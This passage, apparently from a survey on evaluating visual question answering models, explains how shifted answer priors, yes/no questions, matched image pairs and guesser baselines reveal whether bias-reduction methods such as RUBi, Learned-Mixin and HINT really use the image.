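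Moving whole groups uses every question, and a model gains nothing by repeating the usual training answers. However, the model sees no training examples of a test answer for the same question type. This violates Lipton and colleagues' condition that every test answer also occurs in training. The Bayes correction then cannot work, because the ratio of test prior to training prior within a question type has a zero denominator. Whole groups also suit yes/no questions poorly, because putting one answer in training and the other in the test set makes the opposite of the training answer always correct.

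Removing a percentage avoids these problems, but it throws data away. The 90% setting leaves about 101,000 of TallyQA's 224,000 training questions (not counting validation), so a model may score low partly because it had less training data. This affects comparisons between settings, but not between two models at the same setting.

A builder who starts with one pool of labelled questions can combine the two approaches by putting 90% of one group in the training set and 10% in the test set, then reversing those shares for another group. Every answer then occurs in both sets, and every question is used. This seems the better default unless there is a reason to test answers that are new for a question type.

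### One level of shift or several

VQA-CP has a single level of shift, so it can't show how a model's accuracy changes as the shift grows. For the counting models RCN and SCN, the level of shift determines which one does better. On the original TallyQA data, RCN got 71.8% of the simple questions right and SCN 63.2%. When Dancette and colleagues varied p from 0 to 100, RCN stayed slightly ahead while p was below about 60, after which SCN did better. A builder who had tested only at 90% would have recommended SCN even to a user whose priors were likely to change only a little.

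The training time needed to test many levels depends on whether the builder changes the training set or only the test set. If the training set changes too, as in the odd-even scheme, every model needs retraining at every level. Dancette and colleagues report between 5 and 10 hours for each training run of SCN. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) changed only the test set, so one trained model could be used for many tests. They did this because people can often choose their training data carefully but have little control over the data a model receives in use. The disadvantage is that the builder cannot strengthen the training priors.

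Garg and colleagues tested methods that use unlabelled examples to adapt a model to new data. They drew the new test priors from a Dirichlet distribution at four levels of severity, and included a fifth level with no added shift. Two random draws per level for each of 56 pairs of training and test data gave 560 pairs in total. Many of the methods beat ordinary training when the priors stayed the same but did worse than ordinary training when the priors changed severely.

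For simpler experiments, Lipton and colleagues describe two other ways to set the level. One is to remove a fraction of the examples with a particular answer from the training data. The other is to give one answer a chosen probability and divide the remaining probability equally among the other answers.

### One direction or both

A model biased toward even numbers will score well on a test where most answers are even. Dancette and colleagues therefore also reversed the scheme, removing odd answers from training and even ones from the test. Once p passed 80, SCN beat RCN by between 13 and 35 points in both directions, which a fixed bias toward odd or even numbers cannot explain.

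The same percentage does not give the same shift in both directions, however. The original TallyQA sets already differ, as their counts of questions show:

| Version | Even answers in training | Even answers in test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | 40% |
| 90% of even answers removed from training, 90% of odd from test | 14% | 87% |
| 90% of odd answers removed from training, 90% of even from test | 94% | 6% |

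The share of even answers changes by 73 points in one direction and 88 in the other. In the first direction, small removals bring the two sets closer, and at about 35%, half the answers in each set are even. So p, a setting of the procedure, only loosely measures the shift. Builders should publish the priors of both sets along with p.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) has a cleaner design for testing both directions. In one task, a model classifies 582 biographies into two occupations, with the person's gender as the shortcut. In the matched test, which follows the training data, one occupation has 276 biographies of men and 15 of women, and the other has the opposite counts. The reversed test swaps the counts between the two occupations, and in the balanced test gender is unrelated to occupation.

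All three tests use the same biographies, edited where there were too few originals of a given kind. Differences in scores therefore can't come from one test having harder biographies, though the editing itself could have some effect. A model that relies on gender will do best on the matched test and worst on the reversed one. A model that has learned to go against the usual pattern will do the opposite, which could look like robustness if the model were tested in only one direction. Edits like these are much easier to make to text than to photographs.

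### Checking that the images and wording have not shifted too

*Visual Perturbation-aware Collaborative Learning for Overcoming the Language Prior Problem* (2022) reports that VQA-CP draws on about 122,000 images. About 121,000 of them occur in the training set and 98,000 in the test set, so nearly every test image also occurs in training, with different questions. This keeps the two collections of images similar, but the test does not measure how well a model handles new photographs. *ReasonVQA* (2025) instead puts all the questions about an image on the same side of the split and keeps the answer frequencies similar. Keeping all the questions about an image together makes it hard to move whole groups of questions, because the questions about one photograph usually belong to several groups.

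A simple check is to compare how often each word and each kind of object occurs in two sets. Dancette and colleagues compared their reduced training set with the original training set using the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. To calculate it for words, one multiplies the two frequencies of each word, takes the square root, and adds up the results. At the 90% setting, the coefficient was 0.986 for words and 0.9996 for objects. The builder of a new test should instead compare the training set with the test set, because an unwanted shift between those two would do harm.

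Huang and colleagues used a check that captures more than word and object counts. They used a neural network to turn the images and questions into lists of numbers, then calculated each test example's Mahalanobis distance, which is how far it lies from the average training example, adjusted for the normal spread of the training data. They did this separately for the images, the questions and the two together, so that a dataset builder can see which part has shifted. Most of the ten datasets they examined had little shift in the images.

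A model's accuracy can fall sharply even when the measured shift is small. One of the datasets Huang and colleagues used consists of photographs edited to remove an object the question asks about, so that the answer changes. This dataset had the smallest measured shift, but a model that scored 86.3% on ordinary questions scored 69.4% on it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the small number of examples or some problem in the dataset distorted the measurement.

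All these comparisons are between whole sets, but p(x | y), the distribution of pictures for each answer, is what should stay the same. Lipton and colleagues propose a test for this. They weight each training example by the ratio of its answer's test prior to its training prior, so that each answer is as common in the training set as in the test set, and then compare the average features of the two sets. If the difference is larger than sampling error would produce, the distribution of pictures has changed for at least some answers.

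This works for a percentage split, where the builder knows the priors exactly. If the builder removed questions at random, the pictures for each answer should match between training and test anyway, apart from chance and any difference between the original sets. If the builder assigned whole groups to training or test, this check is impossible within a question type, because no answer occurs in both sets.

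### Keeping the test with its own training set

A test set has shifted priors only relative to a particular training set. Huang and colleagues trained a model on the ordinary VQA v2 training set, and it scored 86.21% on the VQA-CP test questions, almost the same as its 86.29% on the VQA v2 validation set. This result is little evidence of robustness, because the VQA-CP test questions come from the VQA v2 training and validation sets. The model had trained on many of them, and its training data did not have the answer priors of the VQA-CP training set, which the VQA-CP test set was built to differ from.

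*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) notes that the VQA-CP training set contains questions from the VQA v2 validation set. Researchers therefore cannot use that validation set to measure the in-distribution accuracy of a model trained on VQA-CP. They have to train a second copy on VQA v2, so the in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores they compare come from different models. Dataset builders can avoid this by setting aside some questions with the training priors before any training begins.

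Pre-training can also expose a model to the test questions. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) addresses this by pre-training LXMERT from scratch on each split separately. The researchers had to reduce the size of the model's internal layers from 768 to 128 to suit the smaller amount of data.

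## Why yes/no questions are hard to use, and what to use instead

A yes/no question has only two possible answers, so a model that can rule out the usual training answer is left with the right one. On a shifted-prior test made of such questions, a model gains as much by reversing its training priors as it loses by repeating them. Yes/no questions are also common, making up about 38% of VQA v1 according to Kafle and Kanan. The main remedy is to ask each question about two images with opposite answers and give credit only if the model gets both right.

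### Two answers can only swap places

When a dataset builder assigns whole groups of questions to training or test, as VQA-CP does, the question type "is there a" has one group for "yes" answers and one for "no" answers. Putting both groups in training leaves no questions of this type in the test, and putting both in the test leaves none in training. The only remaining option is to put every "yes" question in one set and every "no" question in the other.

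In VQA-CP v1, the usual answer to "is there a" questions is "no" in training, and the correct answer is "yes" in the test. Agrawal and colleagues report that performance on these questions dropped by about 70% for all the models they tested. A program that always answered "yes" would have got them right without using the image.

Teney and colleagues point out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that the split also undoes the balancing of VQA v2. When a question's two images have the answers "yes" and "no", the two versions of the question fall into different groups, so a split that separates the groups also separates the pair.

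Removing only some of the questions gives a milder shift. Suppose a builder has 1,000 "yes" and 1,000 "no" questions for training, and the same numbers for the test. Removing 90% of the "yes" questions from training makes "yes" correct for 100 of the remaining 1,100, or 9%. Removing 90% of the "no" questions from the test makes "yes" correct for 1,000 of the remaining 1,100, or 91%. The table shows the shift for other percentages.

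| Share removed | "Yes" in training | Always "no" on the test | Always "yes" on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 75% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 90% | 9% | 9% | 91% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last two columns always add up to 100%, because "yes" is right whenever "no" is wrong. Every point lost by a program that repeats the usual training answer is therefore gained by a program that reverses it. A smaller percentage reduces both the loss and the gain, but no percentage penalizes the first program without rewarding the second.

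### What guessing earns with two answers and with five

Guessing can take several forms. In the 75% row of the table, "yes" is correct for 20% of the training questions and 80% of the test questions. A program that answers at random in the training proportions says "yes" 20% of the time, so its expected accuracy on the test is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%

Another program might choose each answer in proportion to the inverse of its training prior. The inverses are 1/0.2 = 5 for "yes" and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for "no", which rescale to 80% and 20%. This program scores

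0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

A model that always gives the answer that was rarer in training scores 80%. A model that used the image and was right 75% of the time, whether the correct answer was yes or no, would score five points lower.

Suppose color questions have five possible answers, and in training white is correct for 60% of them and each of the other four colors for 10%. Suppose also that the test inverts these priors, so white is correct for 4% of the questions and each of the other colors for 24%.

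| Way of guessing | Two answers | Five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common training answer | 20% | 4% |
| At random, in the training proportions | 32% | 12% |
| At random, all answers equally likely | 50% | 20% |
| At random, in the inverted proportions | 68% | 23% |
| Always the same rare training answer | 80% | 24% |

With two possible answers, a guesser who knows that the priors have reversed scores 30 points above a coin flip. The same knowledge adds only 4 points over a random choice when there are five answers, because ruling out white still leaves four colors. In general, ruling out one of K answers leaves K − 1, though some of those may be so rare that a guesser can ignore them. For example, most counting questions have small numbers as answers, so they are easier to guess than the range of possible numbers suggests.

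Teney and colleagues tried this on a trained model by forbidding whichever answer it ranked first. On VQA-CP v2, its accuracy rose from 43% to 82% on yes/no questions, but fell from 44% to 22% on questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers. They recommend analyzing results on this last kind of question alone. The problem is hard to see in an overall score. If yes/no questions make up 38% of a test, a method that gains 40 points on them and nothing elsewhere gains 15 points overall.

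The model GVQA shows how hard it can be to interpret a gain on yes/no questions. Its lead of 6.3 points over SAN on VQA-CP v2 comes almost entirely from them:

| Model | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 38.35% | 11.14% | 21.74% |
| GVQA | 57.99% | 13.68% | 22.14% |

GVQA probably did not simply reverse the priors. For a question such as "Is the person wearing shorts?", it extracts the word "shorts" and checks whether its image classifier found any. The part that chooses between "yes" and "no" never receives the opening words of the question, so it cannot easily learn that "is there a" usually goes with "no". GVQA also beat SAN by about 3 points on yes/no questions in the ordinary VQA v2 split, where reversing the priors would not have helped. Even so, coin flips would score at least 50% on the yes/no questions in VQA-CP v2, so GVQA was at most 8 points better than chance.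 SAN was well below chance, which suggests a strong preference for the wrong answer but doesn't show how much it could recognize in the images.

### Why builders still want yes/no questions

Some dataset builders exclude yes/no questions. According to Kafle and Kanan, the main objection is that the ones people write tend to be easy. Visual Genome and Visual7W, two large sets of questions about photographs, omit them to encourage harder questions.

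On the other hand, yes/no answers are easy to score, because nobody has to decide whether "bike" should count as "bicycle". The questions can also be difficult. SHAPES, a dataset of simple synthetic images, has only yes/no questions, which test spatial reasoning, counting and inference. *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) adds that a yes/no question already names everything the model has to look for. A model has to come up with "tennis" to answer "What is the man playing?", but it only has to check for tennis to answer "Is the man playing tennis?"

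Yes/no questions are convenient for testing whether a model can verify something in an image, but a good score shows at most that it can do this. A blind person who wants to know what is in a photograph needs a model that can do more than confirm suggestions. Kafle and Kanan conclude that yes/no questions are useful as long as a benchmark's builders control the bias, but that a benchmark should not consist of them alone.

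The bias comes largely from how people choose what to ask. As with the clock towers, they usually ask about things that are there, so always answering "yes" scores 85.2% on questions beginning "Is there" in VQA v1. But in the cartoon scenes that Zhang and colleagues studied, people rarely thought to ask about leaves unless the tree had none, so always answering "no" scored 98% on the 22 questions beginning "are there leaves on". Other priors came from the drawing software. The answer to "Is it raining?" was always "no" because the clip-art library had no rain.

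Kafle and Kanan tested how much such priors can hurt a model. They asked a version of MCB whether photographs contained any people, using 115,542 questions in three wordings, half with the answer "yes" and half "no". The model got 47% right, slightly worse than chance, although it scored 83% on the yes/no questions in VQA v1. They attribute the low score to the training data rather than an inability to learn the task. This seems likely, since people are among the easiest things for a vision system to detect, but Kafle and Kanan did not test this by retraining the model on balanced data.

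### BinaryVQA and the limits of balancing the totals

Borji (2023) built *BinaryVQA* entirely from yes/no questions, arguing that essentially any question can be turned into one. The test has 7,800 questions about 1,024 images, including paintings, illusions and odd scenes such as a car in a swimming pool. Borji wrote the questions, and three online workers checked each answer. Borji left out a training set so that models can't learn the test's regularities.

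BinaryVQA is also skewed towards "yes", which is the correct answer to 4,897 of its questions, or about 63%. A simple older model scored 62.5%, about the same as a program that always answers "yes". OFA, the leading model on VQA v2 at the time, scored 75%, compared with 94.7% on the yes/no questions in VQA v2. BinaryVQA has harder questions and unusual images, so we can't infer much about answer priors from this drop.

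To correct for the surplus of "yes" answers, Borji introduced ShuffleAcc, the average accuracy over 50 random draws of 2,000 "yes" questions and 2,000 "no" questions. With enough draws, this is the same as balanced accuracy, which an evaluator can calculate directly from the recalls for "yes" and "no". The older model's ShuffleAcc was 62.4% and OFA's was 75%, almost identical to their plain accuracies. Each model must therefore have been about as accurate on "yes" questions as on "no" questions, and Borji concludes that neither is biased towards "yes".

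That conclusion holds for the test as a whole, but not necessarily for each question type. A model could lean towards "yes" on questions beginning "Is there a" and towards "no" on questions containing "only", and the two biases might cancel out. A blind model that had learned such patterns from another dataset could score well above 50% on ShuffleAcc. As with the clock questions in VQA v1, a question's wording still helps predict its answer after the totals are balanced.

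Borji also replaced the images with black ones. OFA then got 36.4% right, and Borji takes this score, well below chance, as evidence that the model needs the image. But "no" is correct for 37% of the questions, so a model that always said "no" would have scored about the same. "No" is also a reasonable answer to a question like "Is there an umbrella?" when the image is black. Because a blank image is evidence for "no" on yes/no questions, an evaluator who wants a blind baseline should instead train a model on the questions alone.

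### Asking the same question about two images

Matched pairs prevent a model from guessing the answer from the question's wording. Each pair asks the same question about two images, and the correct answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. The model receives the images separately and gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. Scoring each answer separately would give 50% to a model that ignores the images.

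| Model | Per question | Per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes", or always "no" | 50% | 0% |
| Random, "yes" 80% of the time | 50% | 16% |
| Independent coin flips | 50% | 25% |
| 80% detector with independent errors | 80% | 64% |

However well it has learned the priors, a blind model that always gives the same answer to the same question scores zero on every pair, because the two images have opposite answers. A random guesser that says "yes" with probability q gets both images right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. Reversing the training priors only changes q, so it cannot raise the score above that limit.

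Per-question accuracy does not determine the pair score. A model that is right on 75% of the questions could be wrong on both images in a quarter of the pairs, which gives a pair score of 75%, or wrong on just one image in half of the pairs, which gives 50%. A per-question accuracy of A allows any pair score from 2A − 1 to A, or from zero to A if A is below 50%, so evaluators should report both scores.

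A third useful number is the yes-rate, the share of questions the model answers with "yes". Every correct pair needs one "no", so a model that says "yes" 90% of the time can't get more than 20% of the pairs right. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) ran LLaVA-1.5 7B, an older open model, on six sets of paired yes/no questions. Its yes-rate was over 90% on three of them, although only about half of the correct answers were "yes".

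Chan and colleagues then adjusted the model's attention, which is the weight it gives to each part of its input. In the last eight layers, they shifted attention from the fixed text at the start of the prompt to the image and the question. Without any retraining, this more than doubled the pair score on Winoground, where the model checks captions that differ only in word order. So a low pair score can come partly from a tendency to say "yes", and a model with this tendency may recognize more than its score suggests.

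### Building pairs from cartoons and photographs

Zhang and colleagues made one of the first sets of matched pairs, using cartoon scenes because workers could edit them easily. Each worker saw a scene with a yes/no question and had to change the scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", moving the sun into open sky was enough. Workers were told to try changing expressions and poses first, then moving objects, and only then adding or removing them.

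The workers produced 15,623 new scenes and gave up on 2,137 because the clip-art library lacked what they needed. The new test set was still not perfectly balanced, as about 20% of its questions had no counterpart with the opposite answer. This was mostly because the ten people who answered the question did not agree with the worker who had edited the scene. Zhang and colleagues left these questions out when they scored pairs.

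They trained models on both the original and the balanced data, using training sets of similar size. The table gives results for a blind model and for their own model, which looks at the objects mentioned in the question.

| Model and training data | Original test, per question | Balanced test, per question | Balanced test, per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, original data | 78.90% | 65.98% | 0% |
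| Blind, balanced data | 60.80% | 63.33% | 0% |
| With the image, original data | 79.20% | 68.08% | 9.84% |
| With the image, balanced data | 72.80% | 74.65% | 34.73% |

After training on the original data, models scored only 0.3 points higher with the image than without it on the original test. Per-question scores on the balanced test are also fairly similar across models, partly because minority answers earn partial marks. Pair scores separate the models much better. Balanced training raised the pair score by 25 points, but the per-question score by less than 7.

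Part of that gain may have come from practice with small edits, because the balanced training scenes had the same kind of edits as the test scenes. Also, 34.73% is only about 10 points above the result expected from independent coin flips.

Photographs are harder to pair than cartoons, which can be edited. For VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues had workers look through up to 24 similar photographs for one that changed the answer. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that paired photographs would differ more coarsely than edited cartoons, making the differences easier for a model to find. VQA v2 also kept the usual scoring, which marks each question separately. The lookup table still gets 64% on its yes/no questions, so pairing the data without scoring by pairs loses much of the benefit.

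Contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues proposed for language tasks in 2020, apply the same idea more widely. A builder slightly changes the text or image in an existing test example, usually so that the correct answer changes too. Several of the sets Chan and colleagues used work like this. BEAF erases an object from a photograph, while SugarCrepe keeps the image and changes a detail of the caption. Teney and colleagues recommend contrast sets because they test whether a model's answer changes when it should.

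Changing the question can catch errors that changing the image would miss. Borji added "not" to 1,841 questions that began "Is there", which should reverse the answer. The model OFA gave the same answer to both versions in 738 cases, or 40%. Some of these may be excusable because, as Borji notes, people do not always take "Isn't there a person in the room?" literally.

### NaturalBench

*NaturalBench* (2024) pairs the questions as well as the images. Each group has two photographs and two questions. The answer to the first question is "yes" for one photograph and "no" for the other, and the answers to the second question are reversed. A model fails if it gives the same answer to a question for both photographs, or the same answer to both questions about one photograph. The benchmark also has two-option multiple-choice questions arranged in the same way.

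Its builders automated most of the work:

1. They started with photographs that already had captions and looked for pairs that two image-and-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, matched with the wrong captions. Such photographs are usually very similar.
2. Human annotators discarded pairs in which one caption could describe both photographs.
3. ChatGPT read the two captions and wrote questions whose answers should differ between the photographs.
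4. Two annotators answered each question while looking at the photograph, and the builders kept it only if both agreed with each other on the correct answer.

This produced 7,600 English questions in 1,900 groups, plus 2,400 questions in Chinese and Hindi. The builders trained a blind version of GPT-3.5 on half of the English questions and tested it on the other half. It did no better than chance, but blind models trained the same way scored well on several popular benchmarks. In one of those, MME, the answer to whether an artwork exists in the form of a painting is "yes" 97.5% of the time.

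The strictest score, group accuracy, gives credit only if all four answers are right. Random guessing gets all four right 6.3% of the time. The last column below shows each model's per-question accuracy raised to the fourth power, which is what its group accuracy would be if its four answers were right or wrong independently.

| Model | Per question | Same question, both images | All four | All four, if independent |
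|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 68.9% | 39.6% | 14.8% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% | 90.4% |

OpenAI's o3, from 2025, was the best of the 55 models tested, though today's leading models probably do better. It was 11 points behind people on single questions and 37 points behind on groups of four, where every answer must be right. Most of the larger gap is what we would expect if mistakes on the four questions were independent. LLaVA-1.5's group accuracy is almost 8 points lower than independent mistakes would predict, which fits a model that tends to repeat the same answer. o3's group accuracy matches the prediction, but o3 could still have this tendency, because some groups are harder than others, which raises group accuracy and could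 hide the effect.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent results for small open models. Qwen3-VL-8B got 35.1% of the groups right and InternVL3-8B got 35.5%. With 1,900 groups, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the two models are effectively tied.

Those scores are for prompts that put the question after the image. When Abhinandan and colleagues put it before the image, Qwen3-VL-8B fell to 27.0%. LLaVA-1.5 7B began answering "yes" to everything, and its score fell from 87.1% to 50% on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about which objects are present, and from 12.3% to 0% on NaturalBench groups. Anyone comparing models on a test like this should therefore keep the prompt order fixed and report the yes-rate. Otherwise, the effect of question placement may be mistaken for a failure to see the image.

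### Separating a poor threshold from poor vision

A model can also fail matched pairs because of its threshold. The 80% detector from the earlier example, which always answered "no", would score zero on them, even though it usually gives a higher probability of "yes" to the "yes" image than to the "no" image.

*NaturalBench* measures this with a second set of scores. For each question, the evaluator adjusts the threshold so that the model gives different answers for the two images, then checks whether both are correct. For whole groups, the evaluator adjusts the threshold so that the model gives each answer exactly twice. This adjustment raises group accuracy from 40.5% to 75.6% for GPT-4o and from 14.4% to 49.7% for LLaVA-1.5 13B.

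The builders attribute these gains to removing the models' biases, but part of the increase is automatic. If a model has to give different answers for two images, random guessing gets both right half the time instead of a quarter. For a group, there are six ways to choose which two of the four answers are "yes", so the chance of guessing all four correctly rises from 6.3% to 16.7%. LLaVA-1.5 still gains far more than that. Like the AUC, the adjusted scores measure whether the model ranks the images correctly, not how well it would perform for a user who asks about one photograph. An evaluator should never show a model both images together in the ordinary test, because the model could then use the fact that the answers must differ.

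### What matched pairs cost and what they leave out

Finding good pairs takes a lot of work, and the workers on VQA v2 did not always find them. For the first part of NaturalBench, annotators threw out about 800 of the 2,000 candidate pairs that software had selected. Editing images is more reliable, but cartoons lack the detail of photographs, and an edited photograph may contain traces of the editing that a model could detect.

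Regrouping existing questions takes less work. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) describes NatConBench, which draws two images and two questions at random from within each of 19 categories of an older benchmark and arranges them in groups like those of NaturalBench. Randomly chosen images tend to differ in many ways, so a model may get the answers right from a rough impression of the scene. A question written about one image may also make little sense for another, so a builder should have people check the new combinations.

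NaturalBench consists of photographs that CLIP and BLIP-2 confused, so it is harder than an ordinary collection, and a score of 55% on its groups is not an estimate of how often a user would get a wrong answer. Scoring by groups leaves fewer items to score. A thousand yes/no questions make only 500 pairs, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points.

Matched pairs like those in NaturalBench also show only whether a model's answers follow the image, not whether biased training made it fail. To find out, Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on data with and without the bias and tested both versions on the same pairs. A builder could extend this by training copies of a model on equal amounts of data with 20%, 50% and 80% "yes" answers. If the model withstands the change in priors, its pair score and yes-rate should be nearly the same for all three copies. If it relies on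 priors, the yes-rate will rise with the share of "yes" answers in training, and the pair score will be lower for the two copies trained on unbalanced data.

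## Checking whether a high score comes from exploiting the split

Bias-reduction methods change how a model trains so that it relies less on answer priors. If the correction is too strong, the model favors answers that were rare in training, an effect called inversion. Inversion raises scores on VQA-CP because answers that are rare for a question type in training are often common for that type in the test. Teney and colleagues audited research on the dataset and found that a program that guesses without using the image beat every published method in their comparison on yes/no and number questions. The simple programs they wrote for the audit also work as checks on new methods.

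### How bias-reduction methods can overshoot

Many of these methods build on UpDn, a 2018 model that detects objects in the image and weighs them according to the question. UpDn scores about 40% on VQA-CP v2 with standard training.

*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) trains a blind model, called a question-only branch, alongside the main one. The branch produces a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, and *RUBi* multiplies the main model's score for that answer by this number before calculating the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Suppose the question asks for the color of a banana and most bananas in the training data are yellow. The branch then gives "yellow" a higher number than other answers. If the banana in the picture is yellow, this raises the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.94 and lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06, so the main model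 learns little from the picture. If the banana is green, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20, and the main model learns more. *RUBi* discards the branch after training.

Learned-Mixin, from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), also pairs the main model with a biased one during training. It combines their probabilities for each answer a:

p_combined(a) ∝ p_main(a) · b(a)^g

Here b(a) is the biased model's probability, and g is a weight that the main model sets for each question. Training fits the combined probability to the data, but the test uses only p_main. If b(a) is simply the training prior, and the combination fits the training data perfectly, Bayes' rule gives

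p_main(a) ∝ p(x | a) · p_train(a)^(1 − g)

When g is 1, the prior cancels out and the main model treats all answers as equally likely beforehand. When g is 2, the main model multiplies by 1/p_train(a), which is inversion.

In the earlier dog example, "yes" is correct for 10% of the questions in training and 90% in the test. If g is between about 0.4 and 1.6, the model follows its 80% detector and scores 80% on both sets. With a smaller g it always answers "no", and with a larger g it always answers "yes", which scores 10% on the training questions and 90% on the test. So a method that overcorrects for the prior can score higher on the test than one that removes it exactly. The training data alone do not determine g, because the main model can compensate for any value.

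The Learned-Mixin+H variant adds a penalty to stop the model from ignoring the biased part. In the comparison by Teney and colleagues, the variant raised the score on VQA-CP v2 from 48.78% to 52.01% but lowered the score on VQA v2 from 63.26% to 56.35%.

In adversarial training, a question-only branch is trained to predict the answer from the main model's internal representation of the question, while the main model is trained to change that representation so that the branch fails. The goal is a representation with no information about the usual answer. But the branch's error is highest when it is confidently wrong, so increasing the error can reverse the prior instead of removing it. It can also destroy information the model needs. Cadene and colleagues report that a 2018 version of this method raised UpDn's accuracy from 42.27% to 65.49% on yes/no questions but lowered it from 46.05% to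 35.48% on "other" questions, which are neither yes/no nor about numbers. *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (2019) also found that the approach reduces accuracy on in-distribution data.

### Why attention to random regions helped

Attention supervision encourages the model to base its answer on the parts of an image that people marked as relevant to the question, without using answer priors. One such method, HINT, compares how strongly each region affects the model's answer with how people ranked the regions. Another, SCR, penalizes the model when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, or when the most important region supports a wrong answer more strongly than the right one.

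*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested whether the choice of regions mattered. They trained both methods with the regions people had marked, with the importance scores reversed, and with random scores. The table gives average accuracy on VQA-CP v2 over five runs.

| Training | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
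| Ordinary UpDn | 40.1% | 41.1% | 12.0% | 47.2% |
| HINT, relevant regions | 48.2% | 65.2% | 13.8% | 47.5% |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 67.2% | 13.5% | 47.1% |
| HINT, random regions | 48.1% | 66.9% | 13.8% | 46.9% |
| SCR, relevant regions | 49.1% | 70.3% | 11.5% | 48.0% |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 49.2% | 73.4% | 11.5% | 46.4% |
| SCR, random regions | 49.1% | 74.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% |
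| No regions, all answers pushed towards zero | 48.9% | 69.8% | 11.3% | 47.8% |

Random regions gave the same overall gain as relevant ones, almost all of it on yes/no questions. Shrestha and colleagues attribute this to the change in priors. "No" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test, so anything that weakens the model's preference for "no" raises the test score. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. To test their explanation, they wrote a training rule that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero, and applied it to 1% of the training questions. This rule uses no information about where to look, yet it did about as well as HINT and SCR.

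SCR's overall scores were equal with relevant and random regions, but on "other" questions it scored 48.0% with relevant regions and 45.1% with random ones. Shrestha and colleagues ran their significance tests on overall accuracy, so they could not detect this difference. Relevant regions may have helped a little on "other" questions, where guessing does not help.

The experiment also does not show that attention supervision fails in general. Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that a model's image features often lack the objects it is supposed to attend to. They found that these methods can work much better once this is corrected.

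### Comparing a method with an inverted guesser

The audit's best-known program is a guesser that uses only the opening words of the question. Teney and colleagues counted how often each answer occurred in training for each of 65 question types. A plain guesser draws answers in those proportions. An inverted guesser draws them in inverse proportion to their training counts, so rare answers become common. The team first removed very rare answers, which would otherwise dominate, and kept "yes", "no", "1", "2", "3" and 1,100 others.

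The table shows accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test. The last row gives the best score in each column among the nine published methods compared, so its scores come from several methods.

| Program | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guesser | 25.87% | 9.27% | 2.57% |
| Inverted guesser | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% |
| UpDn | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% |
| UpDn, top answer forbidden | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% |
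| Best published score in the comparison | 72.78% | 31.12% | 47.24% |

The inverted guesser led by more than 10 points on yes/no questions and 18 on number questions. Its near-zero score on "other" questions shows that it has little ability to answer questions.

VQA-CP moves whole groups of questions, so the correct training answers can all be "no". The guesser probably still draws some "yes" answers because the ten people who answered each question often disagreed, which leaves a few in the counts.

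Teney and colleagues note that a simple classifier can tell yes/no, number and "other" questions apart more than 99% of the time. A program could therefore use the inverted guesser for the first two kinds and a real model for the rest. Judging by published scores, about 29% of the test questions are yes/no, 15% are number questions and 56% are "other". An UpDn model trained only on "other" questions scores 45.96% on them. With that model, the program would get about 57% overall, 5 points more than the best published method in the comparison, even though it would ignore the image on about 44% of the questions.

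An evaluator can run the guesser in a few minutes, since it needs only the training answers and the question types. If a method does not beat the guesser on yes/no or number questions, its score on those questions is no evidence that it uses the image. Beating the guesser narrowly is only weak evidence, because a trained model can learn finer patterns than the 65 question types capture.

### Forbidding the model's first answer

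Any bias-reduction method should also score higher than the rule described earlier, which teaches the model nothing and simply forbids whichever answer an ordinary trained model ranks highest.

UpDn's yes/no scores with and without the rule are 82.44% and 42.98%, which add up to 125%. They should add up to about 100% if there are only two answers and one is right. The most likely reason is that the marking scheme can give marks to both "yes" and "no" when people disagree. The sum is similar on held-out training questions (124%) and VQA v2 (126%). Teney and colleagues also report each trained model at the epoch (pass through the training data) where it did best on the test, so the two scores may come from different epochs. This could raise the sum a little, but the two guessers have no epochs and their scores still add up to between 109% and 130% on the three sets.

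The sum changes what counts as chance. A program that tossed a coin between UpDn's first and second choices would score about 63% on yes/no questions. HINT's 65.2% and the adversarial method's 65.49% are 2 or 3 points above that. RUBi, on a different base model, raised yes/no accuracy from 42.85% to 68.65%, about 6 points above the coin-toss score, while its accuracy on "other" questions stayed at 43.2%. These methods clearly weakened the wrong prior, but their yes/no scores are weak evidence of whether the models recognized more.

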